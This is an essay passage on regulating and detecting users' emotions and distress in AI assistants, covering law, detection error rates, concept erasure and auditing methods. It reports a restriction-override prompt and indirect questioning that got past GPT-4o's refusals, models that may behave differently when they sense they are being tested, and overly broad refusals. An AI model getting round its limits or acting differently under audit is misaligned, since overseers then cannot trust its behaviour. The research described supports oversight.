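The Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation draft (2025) went further. It would have required providers to be able to recognise users' states and to assess their emotions and their dependence on the service. The final version drops that express duty, and most of its duties begin once the provider "discovers" a problem. Providers must still look for some problems, though a company might conclude from this wording that it is safest not to. They must identify safety risks to users promptly and be able to warn of excessive dependence, and their safety assessments must cover how they recognise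 users in extreme states. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* is therefore right to describe detecting distress as mandatory.

The Chinese rules also include restrictions that a companion can follow without detecting a user's mental state. It may not flatter users into emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships, and it may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. The second rule does more for a user who types "I should get some sleep" than any assessment of whether they are lonely. Penalties are modest for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, though the authorities can also order a service to stop.

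### How well does detection work?

Among large companies, OpenAI has published the most about how it looks for distress. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, human review of some of the material, and a router that handles sensitive conversations separately. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that newer updates look for "subtle or evolving cues" that risk is building over time, which means the company is looking for more than plain statements.

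In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These shares equal 1.2 million and 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

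These figures count what OpenAI's methods found, not how often the methods were wrong. The 1.2 million exclude people whose signs the methods missed and may include some who were writing fiction. OpenAI's figures for improvement measure how the model replies to conversations already identified as showing such signs. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of conversations suggesting psychosis or mania before an update, and that OpenAI expected 92% afterwards. The 27% figure also shows that finding the signs doesn't guarantee a good response to them.

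As with scowls and anger, rarity means that even a very good detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150;
- 998,500 are not at risk, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.

With the invented error rates used here, only about 12% of the people the detector flags would be at risk. Among 900 million users, it would wrongly flag about nine million people a week and miss 135,000 who are at risk. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the 12% to about 57%, but it would still miss the same number. Real error rates may be better or worse.

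The harm from these mistakes depends on the response. A user who sees a helpline number they don't need loses a few seconds, but one whose mother gets a call because they described a scene from their novel may stop confiding in any assistant. This is a good reason for the Chinese rules to require a clear danger before the provider contacts the family.

Missed signs can be much worse, but they are harder to study because a system keeps no record of the signs it failed to detect. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company was also working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. This is evidence that failures happen and of one cause, but it doesn't establish how often a missed sign led to a death or an injury, or how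 often a referral prevented one.

Some users are also easier to misread than others. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black Americans and volunteers at Crisis Text Line. To protect the texters' confidentiality, the researchers ran a small model from Meta on their own machines to label each message with one of 37 emotions. The labels were generally close in meaning to those of human experts. But when one texter wrote in African American Language about being terribly alone, with only a son who understood at times, the model chose "hopeful", a label that reflected the son's understanding and missed the loneliness. Gong and colleagues warn that emotion labels for messages in African American Language are likely to be unreliable. A company that relied on such a model would protect some users less well than others, even if it followed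 the same protocol for all of them.

### One message under several laws

Suppose someone types, "I've found a home for the cat. I won't need anything after Friday." They may be planning suicide, or they may be moving into a furnished flat that doesn't allow pets. The legal requirements depend on what kind of program receives the message.

| Who receives the message | What the law demands |
|---|---|
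| A program used by an Illinois therapist | The therapist may not let it detect the client's state or reply with emotional support |
| A companion in New York | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation that the user expresses, then a referral |
| A companion in California | A referral if the user expresses suicidal ideation |
| A companion in China | Prompt identification of risk; calming content for extreme emotion; a call to the emergency contact if the danger is clear |
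| A customer-service bot in any of these places | Nothing, under these laws, if it does only customer service |

The EU's emotion rules would not stop any of these programs from reading the typed message, and the workplace ban has a safety exception even for systems that process voices.

The Illinois and New York laws will seldom apply to the same conversation, even though one forbids what the other requires, because Illinois therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The difference also makes some sense, since a therapist's client has a trained person to notice what the message means, whereas the user of a companion app may have told nobody else. But the Illinois Act has no exception for emergencies. On a plain reading, a clinic that received the message overnight could not have software flag it as a suicide risk and wake the therapist.

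The last row of the table is harder to justify. The person might well mention Friday while cancelling a subscription. New York and California exclude bots that a business uses only for customer service, and China excludes customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction. The company may analyse the message for ways to keep the customer, but these laws don't require it to notice that the customer may be in danger.

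### Detecting an "expression"

New York's and California's laws both refer to what users *express*, which may suggest that companies don't have to infer anything. New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, which is something people do. A program could search for phrases such as "cut myself" and report only that they appeared.

A phrase list works badly because it flags a cook who writes "I cut myself slicing onions" and misses the message about the cat. New York's definition depends on intention, so distinguishing the cook from someone who self-harms means working out whether the cut was deliberate. "Suicidal ideation" is even harder to treat as a mere expression, because the term names a mental state. The law in effect requires the company to conclude that the user's words express that state.

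The laws can be read as covering only what people convey. Someone who types "I want to die" and means it has conveyed it. Recognising that they mean it requires an inference, but it is an ordinary part of understanding language and nobody could sensibly object to it. The message about the cat may reveal a plan its writer is trying to hide, or the writer may be trying to get somebody to ask. "Expresses" could cover the second case and not the first, but the assistant sees the same message in both.

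An assistant could avoid guessing by asking the person directly. California's "evidence-based methods" might reasonably include a tested set of questions, and a person's own answer is better evidence than a classifier's score. But the assistant would have to decide when to ask. If it asked only people who seemed to be in danger, it would already have made an inference about their mental state. It could avoid that by asking everyone, whatever they were talking about, but people would soon stop reading the question.

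To detect risk, companies also have to read things that users may consider private. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators may have to monitor conversations, and perhaps keep sensitive mental health information, to comply with California's law. This could conflict with their privacy obligations.

### The free-speech objection

Some opponents of these laws think the government should not regulate chatbot conversations this closely. *Same old playbook, new target*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment protects both the developer who designs a chatbot and the user who chooses what to ask it, though it doesn't claim that the machine has rights. It compares the new bills to state laws on social media, several of which courts have blocked.

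FIRE's best example is New York bill S 5668, which would make all users verify their age and penalise chatbot companies for "misleading" replies that lead to harm. It would also shut certain companion chatbots down for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. With the hypothetical detector above, nearly nine in ten of the people cut off would not have been at risk. The rest would lose their companion just after admitting that they were in trouble. Users who knew about the rule would have good reason not to mention self-harm.

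The objection is weaker against the laws that passed. FIRE's complaint that SB 243 targets undefined "rewarding" features applies to an earlier draft. That draft would have prohibited reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to another analysis for the California Legislature, but the enacted law has no such clause. Users who are shown a helpline number can also keep talking. But the laws still raise a question about speech, because they compel companies to display certain messages, and California's also restricts what a chatbot may say about suicide.

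EPIC, the privacy group that also opposes emotion recognition, replies that chatbots are "products, not people", and that their makers should be held responsible for harm, as the maker of a faulty airbag is. This only partly answers FIRE's argument, because a book is a product too and the First Amendment protects its author. Unlike an airbag, a chatbot can also cause harm through the meaning of its words. The comparison works better for rules about how a service operates, such as a duty to have a crisis protocol, than for penalties on replies that the government considers misleading.

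### Limiting the profile instead

EPIC's proposal would still allow an assistant to understand its users. Early in 2026, EPIC published the People-First Model Chatbot Bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The bill would bar companies from using chatbot conversations for targeted advertising and limit how they use chat content and personal data to profile people. It would also forbid training on children's input, and on adults' input without their consent. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill, and legislators have introduced it in several states.

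A limit on profiling would address the complaint about power more directly than a ban on detecting emotions. An assistant could hear that a caller was annoyed and apologise, but the company might not be allowed to add the annoyance to a record later used to decide who gets a discount. The limit would also apply to typed conversations.

It could get in the way of detecting distress, though. OpenAI says it is researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. ChatGPT would have to carry information about the person's state from one conversation to the next, which is a profile by most definitions. China's rules address part of this problem by restricting what providers do with data after collecting it. A provider needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, and generally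 may not give interaction data to third parties without clear consent. Those restrictions would keep a note about the cat and Friday away from an advertiser, but they would not by themselves stop the companion app from using it to sell the user a more expensive subscription.

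## Can the inference be taken out of an assistant?

A limit on profiling lets the assistant make an inference but restricts what the company does with it. Engineers can also try to stop the assistant from making the inference, or at least from stating or storing it. They can keep the user's voice from the model, train the model to decline certain questions, clear its memory, or alter the numbers inside it. They can also show users what the model has concluded.

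### Withholding the voice

The simplest way to stop a model from using a speaker's tone of voice is to give it only a transcript. To defend this design, He and colleagues cite the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. Likewise, an assistant that carries out spoken commands may need only the words, while a tutor that teaches pronunciation also needs the sound.

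Their experiments suggest that instructions are a poor substitute. In the test with 174 acted clips, they told GPT-4o to refuse if anyone asked it to infer emotions at work or in education. When they then asked it to identify the emotion in a client's conversation with a paralegal, it refused for only 43.1% of the clips, but for all the transcripts of the same sentences. The request also told the model to ignore any restrictions, so 43.1% is not the refusal rate for ordinary users. Still, the same instruction worked for text and often failed for audio. A transcript would have removed the tone whether or not the model followed the instruction.

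Companies can still build assistants this way, since OpenAI sells a streaming transcription model alongside its newer voice models. The loss in performance depends on how much the audio would have added. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that take in audio with pipelines that transcribe it first. When labelling lines from the sitcom *Friends* with one of seven emotions, the best pipeline got 51.8% right and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, working from the audio, got 51.9%. Both got nearly half the lines wrong, so the near-tie mostly shows how little Gemini gained from the sound. The sound did help with sarcasm, where Gemini got 68.1% right and the pipeline 60.0%. On ordinary tasks with background chatter as loud as the speaker, the pipeline lost at most 4.2 percentage points, while the audio models lost up to 12.7.

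Newer voice systems also make little use of tone. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) ran simulated phone calls with four live systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Acting as an emergency dispatcher, every system hung up on a caller who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. Acting as a bank officer, the systems approved a transfer from a caller who sounded frightened in 19 of 20 runs. Three of the four could usually identify the emotion when the researchers asked directly.

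Giving these systems a transcript instead of audio would therefore have changed little about what they did by default, but it would have ruled out a remedy. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion, Gemini held up the frightened caller's transfer in all five runs, and two other systems did so in four. No instruction could achieve that with a transcript if the caller was terrified but used calm words. The test used synthetic voices and only five runs per condition, but hearing fear is plainly useful in a fraud check.

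Giving a model a transcript instead of audio still leaves it the words, which are often the cue it would have used anyway. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) recorded 353 tasks in synthetic speech, each with neutral or frustrated wording and a neutral or frustrated voice. They asked eight models to judge only the voice, but the models still reported frustration in 40 to 75% of clips with frustrated wording. When only the voice was frustrated, the models reported it in at most 3.1% of clips, although human listeners judged excerpts correctly 65% of the time. The frustration in these voices was mild. Seven of the eight models detected strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so withholding the audio matters more for a caller who shouts than for one who is slightly tense.

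Engineers can filter the sound instead of discarding it. *FeatureSense* (2025) reports that an earlier speech filter called Emotionless cut the leakage of speakers' emotions by 96%. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues, 2025) found that people could obscure their emotions with the pitch and tempo controls in ordinary phone apps. Editing a voice message this way protects it without the company's cooperation, though the method is less practical on a live call.

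A plain transcript of the cancellation call prevents the assistant from reporting the decibel level or a raised voice, the two descriptions that European law already permits. It also prevents the assistant from reporting that the caller "sounds angry", provided the transcriber doesn't add "[sighs]" or an exclamation mark. But the assistant can still infer from the words that the caller is angry.

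### Withholding the statement

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers emotion labels from its face-analysis service and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. The company cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across uses, regions and groups of people. It also withdrew labels for gender, age, hair, makeup and smiles, going further than the EU, which exempts smile detection.

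Microsoft continued to supply head positions and the locations of facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. A capable customer could use these to detect a smile or train an emotion classifier. Microsoft also kept the withdrawn features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people, so the technology remained in use and the company decided who could use it.

An engineer can stop a face service from reporting a trait by deleting that label from its fixed list. A chat assistant's answers are open-ended, so its maker has to train it to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of inference about a speaker. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to make an *ungrounded inference*, which the audio alone could not support, such as how intelligent someone is. The model should hedge when it makes a *sensitive trait attribution*, which the audio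 plausibly could support, such as what accent someone has ("they sound like they have a British accent"). The training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%.

Neither list of examples includes emotion. In the cancellation call, the distinction would presumably let the model say, with a hedge, that the caller sounds angry, but make it refuse to say that the caller is angry. This would not satisfy the EU's workplace ban, which covers both statements.

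Training a model to refuse doesn't remove its ability to infer. GPT-4o always refused when He and colleagues asked it directly for a speaker's gender, but when they asked it to classify a student as male or female for a dress-code case, it answered and was right 93.2% of the time. A model may also act on a trait nobody asked about. When the researchers played GPT-4o synthetic voices all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", it recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices but only 8 of the 23 female ones. With so few voices, chance could explain much of the difference. But if the model was using gender, a rule against naming the speaker's gender would not have stopped it.

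Refusals can also block legitimate requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices while still naming the sources of famous quotations. The released model responded appropriately to only 83% of the quotation requests.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live mentions speaker identification and sensitive traits only in its list of subjects that testers explored. That list also includes emotional reliance, but not emotion recognition. The company's clearest restriction on inferring emotions is in its contract with customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers typed messages, which the AI Act doesn't cover under the European Commission's reading. But the ban only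 restricts how customers use the model and doesn't change the model's abilities.

### Withholding the record

A company could let the assistant respond to a caller's mood without saving anything about it. The exasperated caller would get an apology, and the company would record only that they had cancelled. This suits an inference that is briefly useful but could be held against the caller for years. Not saving moods might also reduce emotional reliance, since OpenAI warned in 2024 that an assistant that remembers and uses key details could encourage dependence.

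A rule against storing users' moods would still let a company keep most of the information its retention department needs. The company could delete "was annoyed in March" and keep "asked to cancel in March, stayed for 20% off".

The company would probably also keep the transcript. A model that reads it before the next call can infer the user's annoyance again in seconds, so banning mood notes achieves little unless the company also deletes transcripts or withholds them from the assistant. Companies have good reasons to keep transcripts, such as billing disputes.

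Such a rule would most disadvantage people who want the assistant to remember past conversations. Someone who explained last week that their father had died would have to explain it again, and an assistant that detected a user's despair on Monday would have no record of it on Tuesday. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much less useful assistants become under such a rule.

### Erasing the representation

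Developers can also alter the internal activity that probes read. The best-known method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. It replaces each list of numbers x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average list. W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. P keeps only the part of the rescaled list that lies in the direction separating the groups, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of each list that distinguishes annoyed users from calm ones.

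Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model produces the lists below for four messages, with each number measured from its average, so that μ is (0, 0).

| Message | Writer | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Annoyed | (8, −2) | (3, −3) |
| B | Annoyed | (2, 4) | (−3, 3) |
| C | Calm | (−4, −2) | (1, −1) |
| D | Calm | (−6, 0) | (−1, 1) |

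The calculation for message A goes as follows:

1. *Find the group averages.* They are (5, 1) for the annoyed writers and (−5, −1) for the calm ones.
2. *Rescale.* The first number has a variance of 30 and the second a variance of 6, and the two are uncorrelated. W therefore divides the first by √30, about 5.48, and the second by √6, about 2.45. The annoyed average becomes (0.91, 0.41), and A becomes (1.46, −0.82).
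3. *Keep the part that separates the groups.* The part of A that lies along the line through (0, 0) and (0.91, 0.41) is (0.91, 0.41).
4. *Reverse the rescaling and subtract.* (0.91, 0.41) turns back into (5, 1), and (8, −2) − (5, 1) = (3, −3).

Before the erasure, a probe could add the two numbers, getting 6 for every annoyed writer and −6 for every calm one. Afterwards every sum is 0. Both groups now have the same average list, so any weighted sum of the numbers has the same average in both. *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier, which relies on such sums, then can't get a lower average error penalty than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) penalties. It also proves that no other erasure using only multiplication and addition can do this with a smaller average squared change to the lists. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of deleting a concept from a model's activity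 is a special case of this method.

The guarantee covers the average penalty, not the number of correct answers. A rule that calls a writer annoyed when the first number is above 2 still gets three of the four altered messages right, while a constant guess gets two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still be useful for ranking people when the averages are equal.

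A nonlinear classifier can do better. If it ignores the minus signs, the first number is 3 for both annoyed writers and 1 for both calm ones, so it classifies all four correctly. Language models perform nonlinear calculations at every layer and could in principle use the same information. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can generally defeat every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off. It trains separate erasers of different strengths and measures how much of the attribute a new classifier can recover and how well another classifier still performs a useful task.

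Averages can also be equal across all conversations but differ within one kind of conversation. Suppose annoyance raises a number in complaints about bills and lowers it in complaints about deliveries. The effects could cancel overall, but a classifier that knew the subject of the call could still detect the annoyance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it within each category of a task.

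### What erasure costs

Erasing a narrow concept can reduce accuracy only slightly when the task is simple. *LEACE* removed gender from the lists of numbers that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions from the lists fell from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered lists raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A company that trained a discount model on data from which it had erased anger might likewise find that the model still treated angry customers differently.

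Erasing a user's emotion from a chat assistant is harder because each layer of a language model can draw on the lists for earlier words. If engineers erase annoyance at one layer just before the reply, later layers can recover it from the words "I'm furious". Sofroniew and colleagues think Claude probably goes back to the earlier text in this way.

Engineers could erase the concept from every word at every layer, a procedure that *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. They would have to work from the first layer to the last, because each erasure changes what the next layer receives. *LEACE* tested the procedure on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in models from Meta and the non-profit EleutherAI. Scrubbing raised the number of bits that a 13-billion-parameter Meta model needed to encode each byte of text from 0.66 to 1.84, so the model had become much worse at predicting language. Removing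 the same number of random directions made no difference.

Removing information about annoyance would presumably do less damage than removing information about grammar, which matters to almost every sentence. But Claude, for example, seems to have no emotion patterns reserved for its users, so a thorough erasure would probably also make it worse at other work, such as drafting a reply to an angry letter. The researchers wanted tests with narrower concepts, and warned that a model trained under such a constraint might learn to encode the forbidden information nonlinearly.

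Billa used LEACE to remove pitch and loudness from two open speech models. The table shows the results for one of them, Ultravox.

| Task for Ultravox | Before removing pitch and loudness | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotion in *Friends* | 40.8% | 37.7% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 82.9% | 70.0% |
| Answering common-sense questions | 70.4% | 50.8% |

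The erasure barely affected emotion recognition but seriously impaired performance on tasks that don't depend on tone. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the news stories and questions used synthetic speech and the other two tasks used recordings of actors. In the other model, Qwen2-Audio, emotion recognition fell from 43.5% to 25.5%, but removing random directions reduced it further, to 19.1%. Billa therefore advises caution about the emotion results. The results do suggest that erasing the acoustic signals is not the same as erasing the emotion, since a model can get much of the emotion from the words.

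### Letting users correct the picture

The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built takes the opposite approach by leaving the user model in place, showing it to the user and letting them change it. Recent work suggests that such controls could cover more attributes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses what three open models represent about a user into a single "user vector". Classifiers could read 13 attributes from it almost as well as from the full internal activity. The researchers changed an attribute by adding the difference between the average vectors for two kinds of user, at a strength they had to search for in each model. A "no, I'm not" button could trigger the same operation.

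Correction suits lasting facts better than moods. A user knows their own age and can fix it once, but a caller trying to cancel a subscription won't want to monitor a gauge of their anger, and may have reason to misreport it. If customers learned that the company offers discounts to people who seem likely to leave, many would set the gauge to maximum, which would at least shift some power from the company to the caller.

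A display creates problems of its own. To show "annoyed: 70%", the company has to compute an explicit emotion label that the assistant might not otherwise produce. On a voice call, that could make an ordinary assistant an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. A number on a screen can also look more reliable than it is. Chen and colleagues' small trial of their dashboard doesn't establish whether correcting a user model protects people from bad advice or sales pressure. Letting users state their mood, as Sympatheia does, avoids some of these problems.

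### Which descriptions each method blocks

The table applies the methods to the cancellation call. "Erasing anger" means removing it from the model's internal activity with a method such as LEACE.

| Method | 8 decibels louder; raised voice | Sounds angry; is angry | Will stay for a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Blocked | "Sounds angry" blocked; "is angry" still possible from the words | Still possible from the words and account history |
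| Refusing to say | Not blocked | Hidden from whoever asks, but still usable | Hidden from whoever asks, but still usable |
| No record of moods | Not blocked | Blocked in later calls, if the company also withholds old transcripts | Not blocked if the company keeps past offers and their results |
| Erasing anger | Not blocked | Harder to detect with simple probes | Not reliably blocked |
| User correction | Not blocked | Open to challenge | Open to challenge only if the company shows it |

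No method removes the forecast about the discount, because the assistant can draw on many kinds of evidence to make it. Erasing anger still leaves the caller's wording, past offers and account history. Engineers could try to erase the forecast itself, but they would need data on which callers had accepted offers, and the company could use the same data to train a separate model outside the assistant.

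Least privilege can also apply to what an assistant can do. Bank tellers, an example from He and colleagues, can see a customer's balance but typically can't change transaction records. If the assistant on the cancellation call can only read out the same offer to every customer, it can't use a caller's mood to decide whether to give them a discount.

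## Could an auditor tell whether the rule was kept?

If an assistant can only read out the same offer to every customer, an auditor can confirm this by checking its permissions and placing a few calls. Most assistants have more freedom, and what an auditor has to look for in them depends on what the rule means by "inferring" anger.

| What the rule forbids | A breach on the cancellation call | Best evidence |
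|---|---|---|
| Saying it | The assistant tells the caller, a human agent or another program that the caller is annoyed | Transcripts and messages between programs |
| Storing it | The customer's file gains a note or score for annoyance | The database and the list of fields it can hold |
| Representing it | The model's internal activity differs between annoyed and calm callers in a way that reflects annoyance | Probes |
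| Using it | The caller gets a different offer because they are annoyed | Matched calls and experiments on the internal activity |

Statements are the easiest to audit, and outsiders can do it on a large scale. Huang and colleagues turned their written rules for chatbots into 3,147 checks on replies to 969 messages, with a language model as the judge. Replacing it with either of two other judges barely changed the ranking of the tested models (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). But judges can agree on a ranking and still be wrong about a particular reply, which matters if a fine depends on that reply. The researchers published the 969 messages but kept 229 longer conversations secret to check whether later models had improved only on the published messages. An auditor should keep test calls secret for the same reason.

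Records of users' moods are harder to find if the company calls them something else. A column headed "retention priority" might just hold an annoyance score. In Europe, two testers with similar accounts could call the company, one sounding annoyed and the other calm, then request their files under the GDPR and compare them. A difference in that column wouldn't prove anything, but it would be a good reason to ask how the company fills it in.

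### The same call in two voices

To find out whether an assistant uses a caller's annoyance, an auditor can run a *matched-pair test*, giving it the same request with and without the emotional cue. For the cancellation call, the auditor would:

1. record several speakers saying "Fine. Just cancel it", once calmly and once with annoyance;
2. play the recordings to listeners who don't know which is which, and discard pairs they can't tell apart;
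3. set up test accounts with the same subscription, history and earlier conversation;
4. place the calls in random order, starting a new conversation each time;
5. compare how often the calm and annoyed calls lead to a discount offer.

The audit includes listeners because a recording may not sound the way the auditor intended. Luo and colleagues used the same speaker and task and changed only the tone of voice, yet their listeners heard frustration in 25% of the neutral excerpts and in only 56% of the frustrated ones.

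Wording is even harder to vary without also changing the content. When the same researchers had a language model rewrite 400 tasks to sound impatient, 47 of the rewrites failed a check for missing information, such as a dropped answer option. Rewording can also add information. "Just cancel it, I've had enough" gives a reason for leaving that "Please cancel it" doesn't, and an assistant might respond to the reason rather than the mood.

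The auditor needs many calls because an assistant can respond differently to the same call each time. A standard formula for the number of calls in each voice is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of calm and annoyed calls that lead to an offer. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the voice makes no difference, the test will report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the size entered in the formula.

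If annoyance raises the rate of offers from 20% to 25%, n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 calls in each voice. If it raises the rate only to 21%, n is 7.84 × 0.3259 / 0.0001, or about 25,600. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes about 23 times as many calls because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

A company could simulate 51,000 calls fairly easily, but it would probably notice and block an outsider who dialled its customer line that often. Small differences still matter to a large company, since one percentage point over a million annoyed calls means 10,000 extra offers. The number of speakers also matters, because thousands of calls with one actor's recording show how the assistant responds to that actor, but perhaps little about how it responds to other annoyed callers.

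Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that models are also becoming aware of when someone is testing them. A model may then act differently on real calls, so its behaviour in a test is weaker evidence.

### Loud or annoyed?

The main weakness of a matched-pair test is that a difference in offers may have nothing to do with anger. The assistant may be responding to loudness. It may also mishear the annoyed recording, ask the caller to repeat it, and make an offer only because the conversation has gone on longer.

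Luo and colleagues found that MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, got 7.7 percentage points more of its tasks right when the speaker sounded frustrated, even though it labelled fewer than 2% of those recordings as frustrated. With eight models tested, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about a third of the time, but this gain is hard to dismiss as chance because its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 12.2 points and it appeared in all four kinds of task. It isn't clear what in the voice helped. The model may have registered the frustration without reporting it, but the researchers couldn't check because they could examine internal activity only in the two open models.

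An auditor can narrow down the explanation by adding versions of the call.

| Extra version | What an increase in offers would suggest |
|---|---|
| The calm recording, 8 decibels louder | The assistant responds to loudness at the microphone |
| A raised but cheerful voice | It responds to a raised voice, whatever the mood |
| A quiet but annoyed voice | It responds to annoyance, or to a sound that goes with it, such as clipped speech |

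Each version needs about 1,100 more calls. If offers rise for annoyed voices, both loud and quiet, and for nothing else, annoyance becomes the more likely explanation. But a system that only forecasts who will accept a discount may respond to clipped speech without inferring anger, and it could look identical to one that does infer anger to someone placing calls.

Equal treatment is hard to interpret too. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested audio models as judges of voice assistants' replies. They synthesised 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions each, with a suitable reply for each emotion. When Gemini 3 Pro was given one recording and both replies, it chose the right reply 55.2% of the time, little better than guessing. When it was given both recordings, it matched them correctly with the replies 84.3% of the time.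 So it could often detect the difference between the recordings, but mostly failed to use it when judging a single one.

An assistant could pass a matched-pair test in the same way, by ignoring something it can hear. A line in its instructions might then change the result. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to focus on emotion and intonation raised the 55.2% to 65.3%. So auditors would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model or its prompt.

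Miller and colleagues also asked the models to name the speaker's emotion and, separately, to choose a reply when told the emotion in writing. These tests help show whether a model failed to recognize the emotion, couldn't choose a suitable reply to it, or could do both but didn't combine them. An auditor could run the same tests on a customer-service assistant, provided it didn't refuse to answer.

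### Present in the model, or used by it?

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity could train a probe to tell annoyed callers from calm ones. A successful probe would be evidence of a breach if the rule forbids representing annoyance, but much weaker evidence if the rule forbids using it, because a model can contain information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps ignore.

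The result can also depend on which part of the model the auditor checks. Luo and colleagues trained probes on two open models to pick out the frustrated voice from pairs of recordings. In the middle of the part that processes sound, the probes were right 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. Just before the model answers, they were right 61% and 54% of the time, and 54% was no better than chance. The second model would therefore fail an audit of the sound-processing layer but pass one done just before it answers.

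A classifier that used only 18 measurements of the sound, without a language model, was also right 67% of the time. Some of what the probes detected may therefore have been basic properties of the sound, such as loudness, rather than frustration. But they probably detected more than that, because the middle layers of both language models still held some information about the voice after the researchers removed what those measurements could predict.

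*How High Is 0.6?*, which found that users' wording alone explained most of the success of probes for age and gender, suggests scoring a probe against two reference points. The *floor* is what simple features of the input can predict, and the *ceiling* is the best possible score given the whole input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a classifier given only the transcript identifies a caller's mood correctly 80% of the time, a probe does so 85% of the time, and perfect accuracy is possible. The probe has recovered 5 of the remaining 20 points, or 25%, a much weaker result than its 85% accuracy suggests.

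Some probes do very well by this standard. Researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers to recognise true statements, then tested them on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, compared with 49% for a classifier that saw only the text, which is 94% of the possible improvement over that classifier. An auditor could use the same design by training a probe on complaints about bills and testing it on complaints about deliveries, where annoyed customers would use different words.

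An auditor can test whether a model *uses* the information by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the cancellation example, the auditor would replay the annoyed calls with the pattern for annoyance removed. If offers fell from 25% to 20%, but stayed at 25% when the auditor removed a random pattern of the same size, the model was probably using the annoyance. Each version would again need about 1,100 calls.

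Tiwari, Davis and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told the model to deceive and asked it whether statements were true or false. They split its activity into thousands of smaller patterns and ranked these twice, once by how closely they aligned with what a truth probe reads and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top patterns appeared in both rankings.

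Removing 16 of the shared patterns changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing patterns that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast was weaker on statements the researchers hadn't used for the rankings, where removing shared patterns changed 12% of answers and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5%. A probe therefore gives an auditor some idea of where to intervene, but it doesn't replace the intervention.

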